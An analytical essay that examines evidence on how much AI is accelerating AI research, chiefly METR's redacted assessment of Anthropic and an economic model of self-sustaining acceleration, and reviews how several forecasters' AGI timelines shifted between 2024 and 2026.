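If research proceeds at a constant twice its current pace, someone who thinks the problem needs 20 years of work at today's pace will expect a solution five years later than someone who thinks it needs ten. If the pace keeps doubling every year, their forecasts will differ by only about ten months. A forecaster who expects continued acceleration can therefore be confident that AGI is near while being very unsure how hard the remaining problems are, though her forecast depends on being right about the acceleration.

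The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up all of the work. If two of the ten years go to steps that AI can't shorten, doubling the pace of the rest gives 2 + 4 = 6 years, and no speedup can bring the total below two years.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the actual speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, surveys, and data on Anthropic's training efficiency, computing use, staff numbers and spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information.

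METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

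A confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about the choice of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

One possible reason for that lower figure is that Anthropic had been unusually slow before, which METR lists among the ways it might have overestimated the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's score rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one, but 13 would have been normal for a similar company in the earlier period. The measured acceleration would be 1.9, but about 1.5 relative to the normal rate, and the difference would come from Anthropic catching up.

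Much of the evidence also comes from models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's was higher because it added data from models like these, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The best score on Epoch AI's public index was still rising at about the usual rate in September, which fits that reading.

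METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't begun to increase its training computation faster. That rules out the most obvious alternative to AI assistance, but computation may still have mattered, because Anthropic could have kept adding it at the old rate. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, which gives a speedup from AI of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes the same figure from METR's assessment. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, the same share gives a speedup of about 1.3.

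METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress within the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data, and computation for training and experiments. It found no evidence of significant ones, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR was looking for obstacles to further progress in capabilities that Anthropic can already measure, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic is close to a model that learns on the job.

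METR's summary also gives reasons why the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen further, automating more research tasks could increase the pace again, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. However, the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence.

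The result is stronger evidence because METR hadn't expected it. METR reasoned that a marked acceleration would be surprising because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing computation. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Several forecasters moved their predicted dates much closer after the assessment.

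### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz says this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

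Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would have shown other developers how to go faster and revealed commercial secrets. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

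Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions, and he endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains more specifically that the report Anthropic published in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold, while the private version put the central estimate only slightly under two. Anthropic said in the private version that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

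Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had a financial motive to exaggerate its speedup, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. But its August wording was more cautious in public than in private, which is evidence against exaggeration. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. The more serious problem is that outsiders can't test whether a different reading of the redacted evidence would give 1.3 instead of 2.

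### What kind of help AI gives researchers

People at Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting them, and less by working autonomously. There were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led.

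The speedup from automating part of a job also depends on how long the rest takes. If the 26% refers to working time, and Claude does its part instantly while people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job takes 74% of the time it used to, a speedup of 1.35. To reach 1.7, AI would also have to make the remaining work about 1.26 times as fast. So even on this generous assumption, a good part of the gain must come from helping people with the work they still lead.

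Anthropic staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

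The polls and the benchmark trend could still both be roughly right. Research also needs computers, and more productive people don't automatically have more of them. In a simple model, the pace of progress is proportional to labour productivity raised to some power below 1. With a power of 0.5, progress goes 1.7 times as fast when people become 2.9 times as productive. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. A 12-fold gain in productivity would have the same effect only if the power were about 0.21. Either employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or something other than labour is limiting the research, or both.

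It isn't clear how much of the speedup is due to progress in reasoning. METR measured the total effect of Anthropic's models on its researchers' work, and those models also benefit from better base models, better tools and longer contexts than the models of 2024 had. The index scores partly reflect reasoning, since many of the benchmarks test it, but they don't isolate the contribution of RL on checkable tasks. Neither do the 80% estimate, the staff polls, Anthropic's 26% or OpenAI's figures for its agents' success on research assignments. The proofs of 2026 are more direct evidence about reasoning, but they come from mathematics rather than AI research. A company could separate the effects by giving its researchers the same model at its lowest and highest reasoning effort for a few weeks each and comparing how much they get done.

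The source of the speedup matters to anyone who uses METR's result to show that sceptics were wrong about reasoning models, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know when AGI will arrive. A sceptic could accept that AI has doubled the pace of development at Anthropic and still say that much of the speedup might have come from better programming assistants, which most sceptics expected.

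### When a speedup would sustain itself

If the pace of AI progress doubles, it could stay at that level, or it could keep rising because each better model speeds up work on the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the second case, called *self-sustaining acceleration*, requires. In that case, AI alone can make AI progress speed up, even if companies stop adding people and computation.

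Their basic model starts from *algorithmic efficiency*, which measures how little training computation it takes to reach a given level of ability. By one measure, matching GPT-2's prediction error took a 700th as much training in 2026 as in 2019. Higher efficiency affects the rate of further improvement in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI more capable, which helps researchers find it. Progress in efficiency sustains its own acceleration if

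*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Here, a 1% rise in efficiency directly changes the rate at which researchers make improvements by *a*%. It also makes AI *c*% more capable, and each 1% gain in AI capability raises that rate by *b*%. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* has been well below 1, because ideas get harder to find.

Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so with a fixed number of people and chips, growth in efficiency gradually slows. If AI becomes more helpful to researchers and *b* rises to 0.8, the total is 1.04 and growth speeds up by itself. In this model, even complete automation of research wouldn't guarantee that growth speeds up, because ideas could get harder to find quickly enough to prevent it. This differs from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably"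 cause an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, that self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain since coding agents appeared at around 9% per point. Over ten points, 15% compounds to a fourfold increase in productivity and 9% to a 2.4-fold increase. On these estimates, AI is speeding up research a great deal, but not yet enough to sustain the acceleration.

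The paper was published in September, before METR's assessment, but the two are compatible. Anthropic reached its doubled pace while it was still adding computation, whereas the 15% threshold concerns what would happen if it stopped adding any. They aren't fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR, which also supported the paper. The 9% comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so it may be too high if they exaggerate, as people in surveys often do. But Cunningham and colleagues also found that the gain per point has recently been rising, and Lifland and colleagues infer the same from METR's figures. If this continues, AI could cross the threshold soon, but neither the level nor the growth of the gain is known well enough to say when.

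### Computation, experiments and judgement

The number of experiments a company can run may be the first limit on how much AI speeds up its research. Suppose a researcher takes a week to program an experiment and four weeks to run it on the company's chips. If AI makes the programming instantaneous, the cycle shrinks from five weeks to four, a speedup of only 1.25 times. She could run more experiments in parallel, but only if the company has chips to spare. AI agents that do research also need chips, which leaves fewer for the experiments.

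AI can still help by making each experiment more useful. If one in ten of a company's ideas works and better judgement raises that to one in five, the company gets twice as many successes from the same chips. Researchers call this judgement *research taste*, and Lifland and colleagues base one of their main extrapolations on it. In the runs of their model that matched METR's result, AI's taste in the typical run had reached that of a median researcher by September 2026. They used the model to infer that level from the speedup, and nobody has measured it directly. Cunningham and colleagues treat a lack of taste as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck however many agents a company runs.

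Other limits take effect over longer periods. Past improvements in algorithms have depended on growing computation, and electricity, capital or the size of the economy could constrain that growth. High-quality data might run short, although some of the research Cunningham and colleagues review suggests that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Governments could also slow the use of systems that companies already know how to build. METR's 12-month outlook doesn't cover most of these limits because companies have usually already arranged their chips and power for the coming year.

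Even without any of these limits, AI might speed up the wrong research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as those needed to optimise AI training, from the *broad* ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow ones could improve quickly through a feedback loop, in which AI finds better training methods and these produce models that are better at finding more. Scores on checkable tasks would rise, but models would improve much less at learning a new job. On Anthropic's index, this would look the same as progress towards AGI, because most of what the index measures is easy to check.

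Research on continual learning may be especially hard to speed up because its results can take months to measure. An agent can test a faster training method in an afternoon and measure whether it worked. Finding out whether a system still learns from its colleagues after six months could take six months, unless somebody builds a simulation realistic enough to replace the workplace trial. If companies find a quick and reliable test of learning on the job, AI can try thousands of designs against it, and ten years of work might take five or far fewer. If they don't, and AI makes this research only 1.2 times as fast, the same work will take more than eight years, even at a company whose benchmark scores are rising at twice the old rate.

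## How forecasts moved from 2024 to 2026

Between late 2024 and late 2026, forecast dates for AGI moved earlier, then later, then earlier twice more. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, revised its dates most often. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives its medians from December 2025 and April 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives those from August, and Lifland and colleagues give those from November. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records, published its panel's dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last Metaculus date below comes from the site's list of AGI questions in July 2026.

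| When | Who | Milestone | Forecast | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2031 → November 2033 | None (pooled predictions) |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | AI research and development fully automated | By start of 2029: 25% → 15%; by start of 2033: 50% → 45% | Progress was fast, but not as fast as he had thought plausible |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Automated Coder | Late 2029; early 2032 | New model, in which improvements get harder to find |
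| 2026 | Greenblatt | As in August 2025 | By end of 2028: about 15% → just under 30% | AI did much longer easy-to-verify programming tasks than he had expected |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2028; mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Survey medians |
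| July 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland; Halstead | Automated Coder | November 2027; January 2030; January 2029 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 → 2027; about 2030 → 2027 | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Patel | Was: 95% of knowledge-work jobs automated. Now: AI as good as the best experts in every field | A decade or two → by 2030 | Mainly AI's results in mathematics |
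| November 2026 | Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | AI's results in mathematics and computer science; METR's assessment |

### Nearer after o1 and o3, then later

The move towards shorter timelines in early 2025 began with OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024. Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that the model's benchmark results were well beyond what people had anticipated, but that its release was slower and underwhelming by comparison. Some of the later disappointment therefore came from expectations that the demonstration had set.

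Popular coverage of *AI 2027* also made its authors' forecasts seem earlier than they were. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the scenario as AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, Lifland says that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that it had moved later by the time they published. They still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely year, at 15%, and still have a median of 2031. Readers who took the title for a median would have thought the authors were backing down when they later gave dates around 2030.

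Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was already 2030. The group's forecasting model had given December 2028, but he added time for mistakes he might not have noticed, as he recalls in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By December 2025 his median for the Automated Coder was early 2032. The group's correction for improvements getting harder to find could account for nearly all of this change, without any disappointing results from language models.

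Other people did have bad news to respond to, mainly that reasoning gains carried over poorly to other tasks and that long chains of thought were expensive to run. But the mood was more pessimistic than the measured results justified. Wiblin notes that GPT-5 was on the existing trend in capabilities, yet the public regarded it as a flop. It is impossible to say how much of the 28-month delay in Metaculus's forecast came from research results and how much from mood, because the site pools forecasters' dates but not their reasons.

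### Why Greenblatt expected AGI later after a fast year

In August 2025 Greenblatt calculated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. He nevertheless lowered from 25% to 15% his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the start of 2029.

This makes sense if he had expected more progress. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster gives a 30% chance to extremely fast progress that year, 50% to progress somewhat faster than the historical rate, and 20% to no speedup. She would put full automation by 2029 at 50%, 15% and 10% in these cases, so her overall probability is about 25%. When progress turns out to be somewhat faster than the historical rate, her probability falls to 15%, because most of the 25% came from the extremely fast case. A forecaster who had never taken that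 case seriously would not have had this reason to expect AGI later.

The way Greenblatt redistributed his probabilities fits this explanation. He took 10 percentage points away from the years before 2029, moving 5 to 2029 to 2032, which rose from 25% to 30%, and 5 to later years. When a reader asked whether he was reacting too strongly to one model, GPT-5, the reply at Redwood Research was that the release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned over the whole year.

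The size of Greenblatt's change also looks reasonable, given what he knew. His weakest assumption was that the faster pace might be a one-time bump from o3, and he expected the time horizon to double every 170 days over the following two years. At that rate, AI would take four years to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would have required doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. METR later estimated a doubling time of 89 days. That was probably too low, but the actual pace may already have been close to the one he considered unlikely.

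### Nearer again in early 2026

Programmers began to trust AI agents with whole projects after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and 80,000 Hours describes both as significant leaps in coding. It was less clear whether the underlying technology was improving faster or had just become good enough to be worth using at work.

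By April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved about a year and a half earlier, and so had Lifland's. The AI Futures Project lists several causes, which are of different kinds:

- New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. This is evidence about AI.
- METR had changed its set of tasks, and the new set gave a faster trend than the old one. This is a better measurement of progress that had already happened.
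- Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. He was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he reduced this to one year. This is a change of judgement about what the milestone requires.

Reducing the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At Kokotajlo's new estimate of four months per doubling, that brings his date forward by a little over six months, more than a third of his total change. Opus 4.6 therefore affected his date twice, once through its measured time horizon and again through the impression it made. An impression can contain information that a benchmark misses, so this isn't necessarily double counting, but outsiders can't check the impression's share of the change.

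Greenblatt also revised his forecast in 2026, after one of his predictions failed. He had expected AI's time horizon on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to verify to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood Research gives his new estimate as around 20 times. That fivefold error is about 2.3 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the rate he had forecast. However, he thought the time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's. He now put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, slightly higher than before the disappointment of 2025.

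The Metaculus forecasters moved much less. In July 2026 their date was October 2032, 13 months earlier than at the beginning of the year but still 15 months later than in January 2025. They expected to wait a little over six years, almost as long as in January 2025.

### New methods in August

Between April and August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved earlier by about another six months, to November 2027, and Lifland's by a few months. The group described its timelines as only slightly shorter, but its method for calculating them had changed more.

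Until then, its model had relied on time horizons, and nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. The new preferred method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

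The weak point is the starting value. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the true value was 1.2 and about September 2027 if it was 4.

Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him about the same date. However, he had guessed the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. As a further check, they estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

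The update also changed what the dates mean. Earlier forecasts hadn't been clear about whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some of the authors had assumed they didn't. From August, all the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. If a forecaster thinks a deliberate two-year slowdown is fairly likely, this change makes her published date earlier even though she still expects AGI at the same time as before.

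The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo used the same model and also thought 2027 was possible, but his 90th percentile was April 2030, about 40 years earlier than Lifland's.

### The jump in November

Less than three months later, all the authors thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which could do all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

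The biggest cause was METR's assessment, from which the forecasters inferred that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The inferred speedup also put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Earlier in the year, Second Thoughts had pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI was helping researchers only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted. Either AI's contribution grew extremely fast within the year, or one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

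Someone who trusted the model would start with a 4% probability that the speedup is 1.7 or more, which is odds of 24 to 1 against. If METR's report is five times as likely when the speedup is that large as when it isn't, her probability rises to 17%. For it to pass 50%, the report would have to be more than 24 times as likely. METR's evidence probably isn't that strong, since METR itself wouldn't have been surprised to learn that the overall pace was only 1.3 times the old one. So the report alone doesn't justify the jump for her.

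But the authors had good reasons not to trust it completely. If they thought there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of such a speedup in that case, their real probability was about 9%. They also had more evidence than the report. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extrapolating:

- If AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in July or September 2027.
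- If the productivity gains that employees report keep growing exponentially, it arrives in mid-2028.
- If the share of Anthropic's work that AI can do at each level of autonomy keeps changing as it has, it arrives in late 2027.
- If they keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7-fold speedup, the median is February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May as well makes it later.

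Most of these forecasts rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it, so they are less independent than they look. If the recent pace at Anthropic was a temporary burst, several would be too early for the same reason. The paper doesn't adopt the February date, which was only three months away, and calls its explanation of the model's failure highly preliminary.

Kokotajlo's move from the end of 2028 to some point in 2027 seems a proportionate response. Lifland's change is harder to justify. In August he had given even the Automated Coder only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, and now he thought it more likely than not that a later milestone would arrive that year. That change is reasonable if he concluded that the model had been wrong about how research speeds up, but too large if he treated METR's central estimate as exact.

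A partial test came the following week, when, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI published richer data than METR had been able to and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar metric. Naam's sceptical figures come from OpenAI and Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says he used little or nothing from Anthropic because it hadn't released comparable data. A forecaster who had taken the 1.7 as true of the whole industry should therefore have moved her forecast part of the way back. OpenAI's result matters less if she thought that Anthropic was ahead and would reach the milestone by itself.

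### Christiano and Patel

Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was responding to more than METR's report. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him as saying that he had changed his mind in two months because of how well AI performed on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because of the reported speedup at Anthropic. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe" a third if development didn't slow.

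That fits the AI Futures forecast. Superintelligence is harder to reach than AI that can do all white-collar work, so its probability should be lower, and one-third is just below the authors' range of 35–65%. But the agreement adds little evidence, because both forecasts rely heavily on the same report.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the text of three public lectures, is more cautious about numbers than the coverage of the lectures was. His main claim is that the risk of AI taking over within three years is high, with some of that risk in the next 6 to 12 months. He says that he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to compare this with, so any number is a subjective opinion. Without an earlier figure for the same event, nobody can say whether he changed his forecast too much. He does say that his most obvious mistake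 over the years has been expecting progress to be slower than it was.

Patel moved further, bringing his date forward by at least five years, to 2030. But he also changed the milestone. His earlier date was for automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, while the new one is for AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field," as quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. An AI could match the best expert on any legal question and still be unable to take over a lawyer's job, if the job depends on remembering what each client said months earlier. Some of the shift in his date may therefore come from the change in milestone.

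### Whether forecasters should have moved sooner

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November changes but thought they were months late. In his newsletter, TheZvi, he asked whether people had really needed METR's staff to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz thought METR's report was roughly what anyone should have expected.

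If a forecaster can predict what a report will find, most of the change in her forecast should come before it is published. Suppose she would give a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 60% chance if METR confirmed the companies' claims, and 10% if it didn't. If she thought METR was 80% likely to confirm them, she should already have been at 50% before the report came out. To be at 15%, she must have thought confirmation only 10% likely. The AI Futures model gave such a result a very low probability, so the jump in the AI Futures forecast was at least consistent with the model. Mowshowitz's complaint is really that AI Futures should never have believed the 4%, or should have abandoned it in September.

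He has a point about September, because a published estimate of 1.5 was already hard to reconcile with a model that assigned 1.7 such a low probability. He is less persuasive about the companies' statements in general. They had an interest in appearing ahead, and one of them had been too optimistic before. In late August 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark still thought that extremely powerful AI would be buildable by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz himself wrote in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* that he would be very surprised if progress were that fast. An assessment by an outside group that has seen the internal data deserves more weight than another company announcement, although the redactions reduce that advantage.

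He also says he made his own major changes before November. He now puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is not far from the estimate of the people he criticises.

### Do the swings show overreaction?

Augenblick and Rabin's test of belief movement needs a series of probabilities for one event. Among these forecasters, only Greenblatt gives three for the same event by the same date: 25%, 15% and nearly 30%. His movement is 0.10² + 0.15² = 0.0325, while his uncertainty rose from 0.1875 to 0.21 instead of falling.

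This isn't evidence of a mistake, because the test is about averages. The woman watching two coin tosses also became more uncertain when the first coin showed heads. Greenblatt's movement is also small. Someone who starts at 25% and updates correctly should expect total movement of 0.1875 by the time the question is settled, and he has moved about a sixth of that. If 2028 ends without full automation and he drops straight from 30% to zero, his total will still be only about 0.12.

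Combining the forecasters wouldn't help much in testing whether they overreact, because they all reacted to the same models and they influence one another. Kokotajlo chose a five-month doubling time for uplift partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, although Anthropic's surveys suggested about three and a half months. A better test would need many people answering many separate questions, most of which have since been settled.

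### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast is still decades later than these individuals' forecasts. Its median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 50%). In August, Halstead put the chance of the Automated Coder arriving by 2050 at 90%.

An Automated Coder is much easier to achieve than the panel's AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But this difference in definitions can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is about as demanding as the panel's AGI, since it must be better than the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the AI Futures forecasters gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

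Some of the difference is due to timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before the famous proofs and METR's assessment. The panel's forecasts also allow for delays by governments or companies, whereas the AI Futures dates assume there won't be any. These two factors could plausibly explain several years of the difference, but not twenty.

The remaining disagreement is probably about what follows once AI can do most AI research. In the AI Futures model, AI soon becomes able to do everything else. Someone who expects each occupation to need its own data, tests and years of trials could accept every 2026 benchmark result and still forecast 2050. However, the panel has some reason to move to earlier dates, since the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
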